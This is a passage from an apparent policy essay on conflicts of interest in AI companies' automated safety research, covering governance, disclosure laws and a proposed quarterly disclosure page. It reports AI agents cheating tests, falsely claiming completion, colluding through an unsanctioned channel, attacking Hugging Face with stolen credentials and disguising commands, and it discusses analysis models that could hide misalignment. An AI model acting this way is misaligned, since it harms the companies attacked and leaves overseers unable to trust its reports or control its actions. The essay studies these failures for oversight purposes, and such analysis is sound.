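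Bowkis and colleagues discuss two possible remedies. A company could train AI systems on easier research tasks that people can check, and hope that the skill carries over to harder ones. Or it could break a hard judgement into smaller parts, for instance by having two AI systems debate a claim until a person can settle the point it depends on. But confirming that the skill has carried over requires someone who can judge the harder tasks. Existing methods of breaking up a judgement also have no good way to recombine parts whose errors are related.

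### Whether capability research has the same problem

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith had offered a more hopeful view in April 2025. He pointed out that capability research also suffers when people can't evaluate what AI produces. A coding agent may cheat on its tests, and an AI adviser may flatter a manager's mistaken plan. Companies have strong commercial reasons to solve such problems, and some of the solutions should also help alignment.

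Carlsmith also divided alignment research by how people can check it. Much of it resembles experimental science, where researchers make predictions and test them, and people have a good record of evaluating such work. They have a poor record on questions they can settle only by thinking and arguing, such as whether an entire safety strategy makes sense. He proposed automating the experimental part first and using it to improve the tools for checking the rest. For example, AI researchers could run thousands of experiments to find out when debate helps people spot a false argument.

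Anthropic's study supports the first half of this proposal, since its AI researchers made progress on failures that experiments can measure. The commercial argument is weaker, because a mistaken safety assessment may not harm a company for years. METR estimates that Anthropic's development has roughly doubled in speed, so difficulties with evaluation also don't seem to have held capability research back much. Carlsmith himself accepts that errors outside safety research may matter less, and that solutions from other sciences could arrive too late.

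Bowkis and colleagues explain why undetected errors are likely but don't show how common they are, and such errors are difficult to count. People caught the related failures they cite. When given impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45 per cent of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely said it had finished in 29 per cent of cases. Better evidence would come from tests the institute's researchers propose, such as giving AI researchers finished projects whose results they haven't seen, or asking one AI system to hide errors in a set of papers while people and other AI systems search for them.

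Both sides accept that someone must combine the experiments into a judgement about whether a model is safe. Carlsmith thinks people could do most of that for the first AI systems that match top alignment researchers, while Bowkis and colleagues doubt that even careful reviewers would get it right. Either way, the experiments alone don't settle the question, so a company's wish to release the model could affect its conclusion. Regulators therefore have more reason to trust narrow claims with clear tests than a company's overall verdict.

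### Investigating an incident with the model involved

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing AI agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark of hacking tasks, when about 1,200 of them began exchanging messages through a channel they weren't supposed to have. Around 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Many had tasks that were impossible to complete as instructed, and they were looking for a way to trick the scoring system.

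Two METR employees and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI studying the agents' behaviour. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes more than 70,000 messages and files and about 1,300 records of individual agents, many of them millions of tokens long. The investigators could not read all this, so they had AI agents do much of the analysis. They took no payment from OpenAI but used about $400,000 in free API credits for access to its models.

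The investigators used the credits to run GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the incident. It made up about 5 per cent of the agents involved, and an internal research model made up nearly all the rest. Perrigo (2026), in *OpenAI’s Models Went Rogue. Investigating Them Required More AI*, reported that the investigators warned this reliance on AI could weaken their findings because of possible errors, bias and deception.

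The analysis agents made errors that the investigators didn't notice for some time. One agent left a large amount of data out of a draft chart, and another invented differences between two sets of records. The agents wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis, much of it hard to follow, so METR expects that other mistakes remain.

GPT-5.6 Sol also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent it was studying. One agent had used stolen credentials to submit malicious code to Hugging Face under a harmless-looking description, but GPT-5.6 Sol did not clearly describe this as deceptive. A review by a second analysis agent, running the same model, made the account less accurate. The second agent suggested that the first analysis might have made the behaviour sound too concerning, partly because the other agents had approved it.

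Finally, the investigators saw no sign that GPT-5.6 Sol had lied to them, but they weren't confident that they would have noticed, so they could not rule it out. Anthropic's stock-market filing contains a similar general warning that models used in safety evaluations could conceal misaligned behaviour, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Warns Its Own AI Could Undermine Safety Research* (2026).

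The records were not completely reliable either, because at least 7 per cent contained places where an agent had disguised one command as another. Every case the investigators found was small and obvious. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* says the outside assessment informed the company's own analysis, so a mistake by GPT-5.6 Sol could have affected both accounts.

The investigation still has some value despite these problems. The investigators checked what they could by hand, and they say people could not have done similar work in the time available. They also published their method's weaknesses in enough detail for others to judge it. A company that uses its own model to study that model's safety faces the same difficulties, and has the added disadvantage of wanting a particular answer.

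### A procedure for checking the work

Before its AI systems start the research, the company should write down which tests it will run, how many times it will run each one, what result would count as a failure, and what it will do if a test fails. It should give this plan to someone who doesn't answer to the people preparing the release. Fixing the number of repeats prevents the company from retesting only the models that fail.

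Publishing a plan isn't enough. Among the most-cited trials with industry funding, results favoured the sponsor in 90 per cent of those with an available protocol and 84 per cent of those without, a difference that could be due to chance. *The intersections of industry with the health research enterprise* notes that published trials sometimes depart from their protocols, so someone has to compare the final report with the plan.

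The company should also hide some tests from the AI systems doing the research and from the staff who train the model. Hidden tests become less reliable with use, because a company that chooses between methods by their scores on a test will partly be selecting for chance results. A decision to release a model should therefore depend on at least one test that nobody has used to make an earlier choice. Preferably, someone outside the company would keep that test and replace it after use.

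An AI researcher built on another developer's model should then repeat the most important analyses from the original records, without seeing the first set of conclusions. This makes shared errors less likely and may also reduce favouritism. *Corporate Loyalty* (2026) found that models from xAI, DeepSeek, Anthropic and OpenAI discussed their own makers' controversies more favourably than those of other companies, but found no such evidence for models from Alibaba, Meta or Google. A model that defends its maker's reputation won't necessarily misjudge a safety experiment, but a company can easily avoid the risk. To keep its work from competitors, it can run another developer's downloadable model on its own chips. Models from different developers still learn from much of the same text, so agreement between them is weaker evidence than agreement between independent experts.

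People should check every result the release depends on, plus a random sample of the rest. If 2.4 per cent of attempts involve cheating, as in Anthropic's study, a random sample of 100 has about a 9 per cent chance of containing no cases of cheating. If the rate is 1 per cent, the checkers need a sample of about 300 to have a 95 per cent chance of including at least one case.

The checkers also need to know how often they miss errors. The company can estimate this by having someone plant errors in the work without telling the checkers where. If they find 12 of 20 planted errors and 6 real ones, they are catching about 60 per cent, so the work probably had about 10 real errors, of which 4 remain. This estimate is too optimistic if the planted errors are easier to spot than the real ones, which is likely in the kind of research that Bowkis and colleagues worry about.

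The company should report every attempt, including failed methods, repeated tests, excluded runs and cases of cheating. Chen and colleagues gave the total number of attempts and explained why they excluded 39, so readers can allow for the advantage of picking the best result from many attempts. If a company reports that its model passed a safety test, an auditor should ask how many versions of the model the company tested and how many times it tested each one.

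## Finding out who decides when safety work costs the company

An auditor may learn from a complete record of tests that a model failed, but someone at the company still decides whether the failure delays anything. Job titles often don't reveal who that is. OpenAI publicly pledged compute for aligning superintelligence in 2023, but a vice president of research turned down the Superalignment team's requests for chips.

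An auditor can find out who really decides by tracing a few recent cases in which a safety request conflicted with the company's commercial interests. For example, the head of alignment may have asked for more AI researchers during a product launch, or a monitoring team may have asked to stop a training run. In each case, the auditor should learn who made the request, who answered it, who could have reversed the answer, and what each of them stood to gain.

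Stopping a large training run leaves expensive chips idle and disrupts the release schedule, so a request to stop one will probably reach the chief executive. A research manager may be able to move AI researchers from alignment to capability work without telling anyone senior. Directors are therefore more likely to hear about a stopped run than about a reassignment, even if reassignments have more effect on how much safety research gets done.

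*Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) describes who held which votes at Anthropic after it listed its shares in November. The table also includes the people who run the company day to day.

| Who | Power when safety and profit conflict | Financial interest |
|---|---|---|
| Managers and executives | Assign AI researchers, divide compute, start and stop training runs | Pay and shares |
| Board of seven directors | Supervises the executives and can replace the chief executive | Differs by director |
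| Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes four directors | Meant to have none |
| Seven co-founders, through one special share | Hold 50.1 per cent of the general vote, which elects three directors | Large shareholdings |
| Holders of ordinary shares | Divide the other 49.9 per cent | Shares |
| Amazon and Google | No general vote, but supply contracts | 14.6 and 13.4 per cent of the stock |
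| Employees | Vote on a few limited matters | Shares, in many cases |

### What a public benefit corporation may and must do

Anthropic and OpenAI's operating company are both public benefit corporations, companies whose charters name a public purpose alongside profit. Anthropic says in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) that it must balance its shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people its conduct affects, and its stated purpose of developing advanced AI responsibly "for the long-term benefit of humanity".

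This gives directors considerable freedom to put safety first. One contributor to *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Long-Term Benefit Trust*, a discussion on the LessWrong forum, argues that the board could fire the chief executive and win in court even if it openly expected shareholders to lose heavily. The board would have to show that it had considered shareholders' interests through a reasonable process and found that the public interest outweighed them.

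Delaware's statute largely supports this view, but it equally protects a board that favours profit. Directors meet their duty if their decision is informed, disinterested and not so unreasonable that no person of sound judgement would approve it. The statute doesn't specify how much weight each interest should get. Under the statute, owning the company's shares doesn't by itself give a director a conflict of interest when balancing those interests, although research ethics would treat it as a textbook conflict.

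Only shareholders can sue to enforce the balance, so a member of the public who thinks Anthropic has neglected safety can't. The listing made it easier for shareholders to sue. In a private company, the plaintiffs need 2 per cent of the shares, which would have cost roughly $30 billion at Anthropic's offer price of $83. In a listed company, they need only $2 million worth, or about 24,000 shares at that price. A safety campaigner could raise that much, but so could an investor who thinks the company spends too much on safety. Either would have trouble winning against a board that had kept good minutes.

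### Anthropic's trust and its founders

The Long-Term Benefit Trust is the part of Anthropic's structure designed to resist commercial pressure. It holds a single special share that pays nothing, but it elects directors who could in principle replace the chief executive.

But the trust's majority on the board is narrow. One of its four seats needs an additional approval, according to Zinner, and with that seat empty the board could split three to three. The trustees serve renewable one-year terms, and a majority of them appoints new trustees after notifying a committee of Anthropic's board. This keeps shareholders from picking the trustees, but it gives outsiders no way to remove trustees who have become too comfortable with management.

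The four trustees at the listing were Neil Shah, who runs a global health organisation; Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve; and Christopher Stubbs, a physicist. None is an alignment researcher. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes that the trust looks like "a good governance body, not an AI safety body". The trustees could hire advisers, but they would first have to know there was an issue to ask about.

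*Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) notes that the S-1 explicitly denies the trust any authority over daily management or strategy. Suppose executives move half of the AI researchers working on alignment to the next model. The trustees would have to find out, persuade or replace their directors, and wait for the board to instruct the chief executive, by which time the model might be finished.

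The listing strengthened the founders. Their special share will keep its 50.1 per cent of the general vote however many new shares Anthropic issues. It lapses only after the group that holds it has included fewer than three of the seven founders for 90 days, according to *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026). If most of the founders can't agree on how to vote, the share follows the votes of ordinary shareholders, so a split over something important would give investors more influence. Mowshowitz adds that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust.

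Each founder owns about 240 million ordinary shares, worth nearly $20 billion at the offer price, and has pledged to give away 80 per cent of that stake. A founder who keeps the pledge would still have about $4 billion. If a delay cut the share price by a tenth, that founder would lose about $400 million and the causes they support would lose about $1.6 billion. The pledge greatly reduces the personal financial motive, but a founder who cares about those causes still has a reason to want a high share price.

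### Bills that no vote can cancel

Outside investors can't force the founders out, which removes one common source of pressure on a listed company, but Anthropic still has to meet its contracts with suppliers and lenders. Zinner reports that about $70.7 billion of its commitments fall due in the twelve months after September 2026, equal to 60 per cent of the roughly $117 billion it netted from selling shares. Its commitments total about $900 billion, nearly all for compute and infrastructure.

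Google, Nvidia, AMD, Broadcom and Microsoft sell Anthropic chips or computing capacity, directly or through partners, and all five bought non-voting shares alongside the listing. Their contracts determine when Anthropic can draw on certain financing and what happens if it fails to pay rent. Zinner found no evidence that a supplier had used its rights under these contracts to pressure the company.

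The money from the listing could pay for a pause of some months. A long pause would be much harder, because Anthropic made its commitments on the assumption that revenue would keep growing. In Mowshowitz's reading of the S-1, Anthropic's business is built on AI that improves its successors, and the company expects to lose to its rivals if it doesn't achieve this. That plan is relevant to a promise by Amodei, the chief executive, who writes that if Anthropic ever came to believe it could not build AI safely, "we would stop". He doesn't say whose belief would count.

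### OpenAI's foundation and safety committee

OpenAI's structure gives safety a stronger legal position than Anthropic's does in some respects. When OpenAI reorganised in October 2025, it agreed terms with the attorneys general of California and Delaware. The non-profit OpenAI Foundation appoints and can remove the operating company's directors. On safety and security questions, those directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests, whereas Anthropic's directors have to balance the two.

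The foundation also has a Safety and Security Committee, which reviews how OpenAI develops and deploys its models. It can require further safeguards and can halt a release even if the model satisfies the company's own risk thresholds. This power is closer to a veto than any the Long-Term Benefit Trust has. But a company can use a model internally for months without releasing it, and power over releases has little effect on what AI researchers work on in the meantime.

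There are two reasons to doubt the foundation's independence. It received about 26 per cent of the operating company's shares in the reorganisation, so its wealth depends on OpenAI's commercial success, while Anthropic's trust has no such stake. The foundation and the company also started with almost the same directors, and directors who have approved a plan for the company are unlikely to overrule it for the foundation. Zico Kolter, who chaired the safety committee, was the only foundation director who did not also sit on the company's board, though the agreement called for a second such director within a year.

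An auditor should ask for the committee's minutes and find out whether it has ever stopped or delayed a release against management's wishes. If it never has, the auditor should ask how many releases it seriously questioned.

### The threshold Anthropic expected to meet

Anthropic's safety policy includes a threshold for AI that accelerates AI research. On 10 November 2026, nine days before its shares began trading, the company disclosed in an amended filing that it had met this threshold. It based the decision on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress", not on what it had observed from current ones.

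There are two ways to meet the threshold, as Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, explains. One is to have a model that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, which the company said its newest model was not close to doing. The other is for Anthropic to "observe or expect" a doubling in the pace of progress, so that one year brings as much as two would at the baseline rate. The policy attaches several conditions to the second route:

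- The pace must have doubled compared both with what Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI and with the fastest sustained progress it has seen without such help.
- It must be plausible that automation accounts for a substantial part of the increase, as opposed to extra staff or compute.
- The trend must seem likely to lead to still greater acceleration if it continues.

Doubling researchers' productivity doesn't count by itself, because other factors may limit their output. Anthropic clarified this in April 2026, after readers found the wording ambiguous.

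The evidence was already close to the threshold in the summer. Anthropic's August risk report put the acceleration at less than a factor of two. METR, which saw the unredacted version, calculated a factor of 1.97 from Anthropic's figures, or about eleven days less progress per year than a full doubling. METR thought it plausible that Anthropic had crossed the threshold by 15 July, though most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking it had not.

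Anthropic revised its filing twice in the following weeks. On 26 October it warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards. On 2 November it added that this had already happened, and that it might "imminently" meet the threshold. The third version contained the decision. Zinner found no separate announcement on Anthropic's news or policy pages.

Relying on expectations is sensible, because benchmark results show how fast research was going some months ago, and a company that waited for them would make its safety decisions too late. But outsiders can check an observed speed-up against data, while a forecast depends on the judgement of whoever makes it. Anthropic withheld its forecasts for future models from METR's public assessment, and the filing didn't specify which models Anthropic had in mind or how much acceleration it expected from them.

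Anthropic also left unclear who made the decision, attributing it only to "we" in its announcement. Under the company's 2025 policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer made the final decision on capability thresholds. Anthropic had appointed Jared Kaplan, one of its co-founders, as Responsible Scaling Officer in 2024. If that arrangement still held in November, two people with about $20 billion of shares each made the decision. An auditor should confirm this and ask whether the trustees saw the forecasts before the decision.

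It is hard to say which way the conflict of interest pushed Anthropic. Admitting that AI development is accelerating invites regulation, but it also shows investors that the company's plan is working. Securities law gave Anthropic another reason to disclose the acceleration, because omitting important information from a prospectus can lead to lawsuits. The decision to disclose may well have been cautious, but it is weak evidence that Anthropic would make a cautious decision that investors disliked.

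Meeting the threshold also placed little burden on Anthropic at first. The policy describes plans to record critical development work, use AI to watch for dangerous behaviour by people and AI systems, and assess alignment more systematically. Under the terms adopted in February, it requires a pause only if Anthropic also has clear evidence of a significant lead. Anthropic said it was still "evaluating the implications", which left its executives free to decide what the AI researchers would do next.

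### Employees

Employees know more about these decisions than trustees do, and many of them are worried. Mowshowitz reports in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that by late July 2026, 1,224 employees of frontier AI companies had signed the open letter asking the US government to support tools for pacing automated AI development. The think tank IFP later put the number at more than 1,300. According to a count on 28 July that used staff numbers from LinkedIn, 9.8 per cent of Anthropic's employees had signed, along with 3.3 per cent of OpenAI's and 1.9 per cent of Google DeepMind's.

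The letter is good evidence of concern, but it does little to show that employees can restrain their employers. It made no requests of the companies themselves. Amodei and Pachocki both signed it, and Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed it, so employees risked little by signing. Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, called it "softpedaling" and objected that phrases such as "emerging risks" could mean almost anything. Mowshowitz replied that the vagueness was deliberate and had brought in more signatures.

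Employees stand to lose more if they openly oppose their employer. An engineer might have $4 million in shares that vest, or become fully theirs, in equal parts over four years. Resigning after one year would mean giving up $3 million, along with colleagues, references and access to the best models. The listing reduces this pressure a little, because employees can eventually sell the shares they already own and then speak without worrying about the share price, but they would still lose any unvested shares if they resigned.

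The researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026. *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee* (Trent, 2026) quotes Coxon as saying that AI developers sincerely think their technology "could kill us all by the end of the decade". Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment work at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was right and put the chance of this happening within ten years above 10 per cent. Trent treats such warnings as marketing, which is a poor explanation of a resignation, because the person resigning gives up a good deal and the resignation doesn't help the company recruit.

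Hubinger's position reflects a common view at these companies that committed insiders are the best safeguard. Amodei argues that the risks of AI depend heavily on the choices of the people who build it. If everyone who worries about the technology leaves, people who worry less will make those choices. An alignment lead who stays can question a weak experiment, argue for more compute and notice when a project quietly loses its AI researchers. A regulator may not learn of these problems until a year later, if at all.

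The objection is that insiders can resign but can't veto a decision. A resignation may embarrass the company, but it doesn't return any AI researchers to safety work, and it removes someone who would have argued for doing so. Employees came close to a collective veto once, at OpenAI in November 2023, when more than 700 of about 770 threatened to quit unless the board reinstated Sam Altman. They were overruling the non-profit directors who were supposed to put the mission first, and many of the employees expected to sell shares at a valuation of about $86 billion. Nobody has organised a threat on that scale to protect a safety team.

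In February 2026, Anthropic expanded its internal channels for reporting breaches of its safety policy, and some employees also have legal protection as whistleblowers. But employees can only report a broken rule, and the policy sets no minimum share of AI labour for safety. A manager who moves AI systems from safety research to capability work therefore hasn't done anything an employee could report.

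Automation also reduces the number of people who might object. Suppose each person who knows about a bad decision has a 10 per cent chance of speaking out, independently of the others. With 50 people on a project, the chance that at least one person speaks out is more than 99 per cent (1 − 0.9^50). If three people and several hundred AI systems do the same work, that chance falls to 27 per cent.

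## What companies must disclose and what disclosure achieves

With fewer people able to speak out, outsiders depend more on what the law makes a company disclose. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on frontier AI, and the European Union has a code of practice that helps companies comply with its AI Act. None of these requires a company to report how it divides AI labour or compute between safety and capability research. They require disclosures on related subjects, though, and some regulators could ask for that breakdown.

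### The four sets of rules

The state laws are the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, which contains the amended RAISE Act, and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315). Their main duties apply to companies with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. The EU's computing threshold is normally 10^25. The table draws on the state texts, a comparison by METR (2026), and the penalties in the EU's AI Act.

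| | California | New York | Illinois | EU code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; framework and audits January 2028 | August 2025; enforcement from August 2026 |
| Safety framework | Publish and follow it | Publish and follow it, in more detail | Publish and follow it | Send it to the regulator; publish a summary if necessary |
| Internal use | Confidential summaries of risk assessments, normally every three months | Same | Same | Assess risks throughout development |
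| Serious incidents | Report within 15 days | Report within 72 hours | Report within 72 hours | Report within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Yearly independent audit | No | No | Yes | No, but outside evaluators test most new frontier models |
| Whistleblowers | Protected | No provisions | Protected | Companies promise not to retaliate |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | Same as New York | 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
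| Division of compute or AI labour | No duty to report | No duty to report | No duty to report | No duty to report |

A safety framework describes how a company assesses and reduces catastrophic risks. The state laws define these as risks of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. A state attorney general can seek a fine if a company breaks its own framework, so the promises in it are legally binding. But the company writes the framework and can weaken it, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. If a company promised in its framework to publish its safety share every quarter, it would have to do so until it removed the promise.

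The state fines are small for companies of this size. At Anthropic's rate of spending in the second quarter of 2026, $1 million pays for about 24 minutes of compute and infrastructure. The EU's maximum fine for a company with $50 billion in turnover would be $1.5 billion.

The EU fines apply to breaches of the AI Act, not of the code, which the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) describes as voluntary. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have signed the code, but Meta has not and must show in another way that it complies with the Act. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to request information, demand access to models and order recalls, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

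### Models that never leave the company

Under the state laws, a company must publish a report on a model's risks when it releases the model to others. Internal use doesn't trigger this duty. Instead, the company sends the state a summary every three months of any assessment it has made of catastrophic risk from internal use. In California, it can switch to another reasonable schedule by giving written notice, but in New York the regulator must agree to the change. All three states exempt these summaries from public-records requests, so investors and journalists can't get them that way.

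The EU's position is less clear. The code's text, in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, calls for simple risk checks throughout a model's development and a full assessment before the model goes on the market. But the AI Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market, so a company could argue that a model it uses only for its own research falls outside the Act.

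Alan Chan and Sam Manning, researchers at the think tank GovAI, think internal use is already a problem. In October, *'We can't trust them completely'* (Gioino, 2026) reported their warning that companies often run their most powerful models internally with key safeguards switched off. Chan said these models "haven't necessarily gone through a bunch of safety testing", and that the tests companies publish before a release may not reflect how they have used the model. He thought missing safeguards may have contributed to recent incidents, but he didn't name one.

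Gioino notes that both leading companies have admitted to running tests without safeguards. OpenAI deliberately left them off for the test that led to the attack on Hugging Face. Anthropic's Claude models broke into three companies' systems during tests that lacked the monitoring and filters used for the public versions.

Companies can have a good reason to switch off filters in such tests, since they learn little about how well a model can hack if it refuses to try. That reason doesn't apply to monitoring, which could have alerted staff without affecting the result. It also doesn't apply to everyday research, where safeguards may be inconvenient because they block or delay an AI researcher's work. The two admissions concern tests, so they don't show how often companies run AI researchers without safeguards. A risk report should say which safeguards were active during internal use, since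 a model that is safe with its public filters may not be safe without them.

### Incidents that nobody has to report

The state laws cover four kinds of critical safety incident. Three require that someone has been hurt or that a catastrophic risk has caused harm. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring. The deception counts only if it happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and shows a materially increased catastrophic risk.

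IFP concludes that neither California's law nor New York's would have required OpenAI to disclose a recent incident in which an internal model reached the open internet and hacked other companies. One could dispute this in the Hugging Face case, because the agents were being tested on hacking, not deception, and Manning said they had tried to cover their tracks. But OpenAI could reply that the attack didn't materially increase the risk of a catastrophe. The company makes that judgement first, and if it decides the incident doesn't qualify, the state may never hear of it.

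A federal bill introduced in June 2026, the AI Incident Reporting Act, would go further. According to IFP, it would require reports on internal models that, without being prompted, have shown they can materially accelerate or automate advanced AI research. The government would then learn when AI systems that do research had become powerful enough to matter, but not how a company was dividing their work.

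### Audits and whistleblowers

From 2028, large developers in Illinois must hire an independent auditor every year. Neither party may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's pay can't depend on the findings. The company still chooses and pays the auditor, who may hope for next year's contract. A draft federal bill would have the government license and oversee such auditors (DLA Piper, 2026).

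The Illinois audit tests whether a company followed the required procedures, not whether its models are safe. An auditor could give a clean report to a company that had moved all its AI researchers to capability work, as long as its framework allowed this. The company must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days. The state can also ask for access, but the company may redact that copy too.

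California's whistleblower rules give the strongest protection to employees responsible for managing the risk of critical safety incidents. These employees may report a violation, or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a superior or a colleague with authority to act. Other employees in California have general protection when they report a breach of the law. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel, update the employee who made the report every month and inform directors every quarter.

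Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) presents that channel as an improvement on California's SB 53, which already requires it. The clearer difference is that Illinois also bars retaliation for disclosing any violation of its act in good faith, without limiting who may receive the information. METR thinks this might protect an employee who goes to the press. Employees whose contracts fall under EU law have enforceable protection, but many of the people who know about these decisions work in California.

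Employees would have more to report if the company published its safety share. All three state laws prohibit materially false or misleading statements about how a company manages catastrophic risk, with an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith. An employee who knew a published figure was false would have a plausible case to take to the attorney general.

### Who could ask for the missing figure

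The EU code comes closest to covering the division of resources. According to METR, signatories must give suitable staff, money and compute to the people who oversee and manage risk, and adequate resources to their evaluation teams. But this requirement covers risk management rather than research on later systems, and the code doesn't specify an amount.

New York's law authorises the office that administers it to consider additional reporting requirements that would promote safety and transparency. The office could probably use this power to require companies to report their safety share without a new law. A company might challenge such a rule in court, arguing that it goes beyond the law's purpose.

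IFP recommends that companies voluntarily publish much more about automated AI research, including how they divide compute between tasks. But most of its suggested categories are stages of work, such as pretraining, later training and serving customers. Safety and capability research both involve training and running models, so a company could publish this breakdown without revealing what share of its compute goes to safety research.

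### Duties to investors

Anthropic's listing made it subject to further disclosure rules, which exist to protect investors. A listed US company must file quarterly and annual reports and disclose certain important events within four business days. What it must disclose often depends on whether a fact is material, meaning a reasonable investor would probably consider it important. For an uncertain event, courts consider both how likely it is and how large its effect would be. A 1 per cent chance of an accident that would halve the value of a $1 trillion company is an expected loss of $5 billion, which many investors would want to know about.

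But a listed company doesn't have to disclose every material fact. In *Macquarie v. Moab* (2024), the US Supreme Court held that under the main anti-fraud rule, investors can sue over an omission only if it makes the company's other statements misleading. Anthropic could therefore stay silent about a falling safety share, but it would take a serious legal risk if it told investors that safety research was a growing priority while cutting that research. The rules for a prospectus are stricter, because investors can also sue if it leaves out required facts.

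Investors may also welcome a cut in the share of resources spent on safety if it means the next product is released sooner. The same cut could be material at Anthropic but not at Google's parent, Alphabet, where AI research is one part of a much larger business. Securities law is therefore better at catching misleading claims about safety than at revealing neglect of it.

Federal law protects employees of listed companies who report suspected securities fraud, whatever their job. The Securities and Exchange Commission can also pay a whistleblower 10 to 30 per cent of the money it collects when the penalties exceed $1 million.

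Public statements can also have legal consequences outside securities law. On 12 November 2026, Public Citizen and other non-profits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco. They want the court to block further development of the most advanced models, as Claims Journal reported in *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026). They are suing under California's law against unfair business practices and cite warnings by the companies' leaders that AI could threaten humanity.

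A court order halting frontier development would be extraordinary. If the case goes far enough, it could more realistically help by letting the plaintiffs demand internal documents about how the companies balance safety against speed. But the suit also gives executives a reason to speak less openly, because their frankest warnings have become evidence against them.

### The coin-jar experiment

Disclosing a conflict of interest can make its effects worse. Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore showed this in an experiment reported in *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005). Students estimated the value of jars of coins and earned more for accurate answers. They saw each jar only briefly and from a distance. Advisers who could examine the jars more closely suggested a value for each one.

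Some advisers also earned more when the estimate was accurate. Others earned more when it was high, which gave them a reason to exaggerate. The researchers told only some of the estimators about this second arrangement.

| What the adviser was paid for | Average suggestion | Average estimate |
|---|---|---|
| An accurate estimate | $16.48 | $14.21 |
| A high estimate, without disclosure | $20.16 | $16.81 |
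| A high estimate, with disclosure | $24.16 | $18.14 |

Disclosure raised the advisers' average suggestion by $4. Estimators who were told about the conflict of interest discounted the suggestion by only $2.67 more than those who were not, so their estimates were still $1.33 higher. They also earned less money, while their advisers earned more. The researchers suggested that some advisers exaggerated to make up for the distrust they expected, and that others felt freer to mislead people who had been warned.

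Later experiments found conditions that change the result. Bryan Church and Xi Kuang found in 2009 that disclosure worked better when the people receiving advice could punish the adviser. In *The Burden of Disclosure* (2013), Sunita Sah, Loewenstein and Cain found that people trusted advice less after a disclosure but felt more pressure to follow it, partly because refusing would look like an accusation. The pressure fell when someone other than the adviser made the disclosure, or when people could decide in private. In *Nothing to Declare* (2014), Sah and Loewenstein let advisers choose whether to accept a conflict of interest. When advisers had to disclose a conflict, most avoided having one and gave better advice.

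Unlike a student in a coin-jar experiment, an AI company deals with the same regulators and customers for years, so it has a reputation to lose. It also can't eliminate its conflict of interest, because it needs revenue from more capable models. It can reduce the conflict, for example by not tying a safety manager's bonus to a release date. A duty to disclose such bonuses might persuade a company to drop them.

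The estimators' main difficulty was that they knew which way the advice was biased but not by how much. Readers of a risk report are in the same position if the company discloses only that it has a financial interest in the model. They also need facts about the company's decisions that they can compare over time and that someone else can check.

### A one-page disclosure

A company could publish the following page every quarter. The entries are for a hypothetical company, and AI labour is valued at the prices customers pay.

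| Item | This quarter | Previous quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Research as a share of all compute | 55 per cent | 55 per cent |
| Safety share of research compute, counting all safety work | 9 per cent | 9 per cent |
| Safety share of research compute, counting only work with little commercial value | 3 per cent | 5 per cent |
| Safety share of AI labour used for research | 6 per cent | 8 per cent |
| Model generation used by safety teams | One behind capability teams for 40 days | Same as capability teams |
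| Safety results produced by AI researchers | 400 | 250 |
| Results that people checked | 60 (15 per cent), with errors in 6 | 75 (30 per cent), with errors in 8 |
| Results used in release decisions that people checked | 22 of 22 | 18 of 18 |
| Safety projects abandoned | 9 of 31; 5 because they lost compute or AI labour | 3 of 28; all because the method failed |
| AI labour used for research without the public safeguards | 12 per cent | 4 per cent |
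| Redacted passages in risk reports | 3, each with its subject, length and reason | 1, with its subject, length and reason |
| Changes to definitions | None | None |
| Executive responsible for these figures | Name | Name |

If the company had published only its overall safety share, which stayed at 9 per cent, its safety research would have appeared unchanged. The full page shows that the research got worse in several ways. The company did less safety research that had no commercial use, gave safety teams an older model for over a month and took resources away from five projects. People also checked a smaller share of the results. If the 340 unchecked results contained errors at the same rate as the checked ones, about 34 of them would be wrong.

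These changes may have good explanations. For instance, safety teams might have received the new model late because of a security problem. But with the disclosure, a director could ask about the delay, and a journalist could see whether it happened again the next quarter.

A company could still improve its figures without improving its research, by running many cheap safety experiments of little value or by never starting difficult projects that it might have to abandon. The page would also be only as reliable as the records behind it, so someone outside the company should check a sample of the entries. Disclosure should take only modest extra work, because companies already collect some of this information and have published parts of it.

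### The case for secrecy

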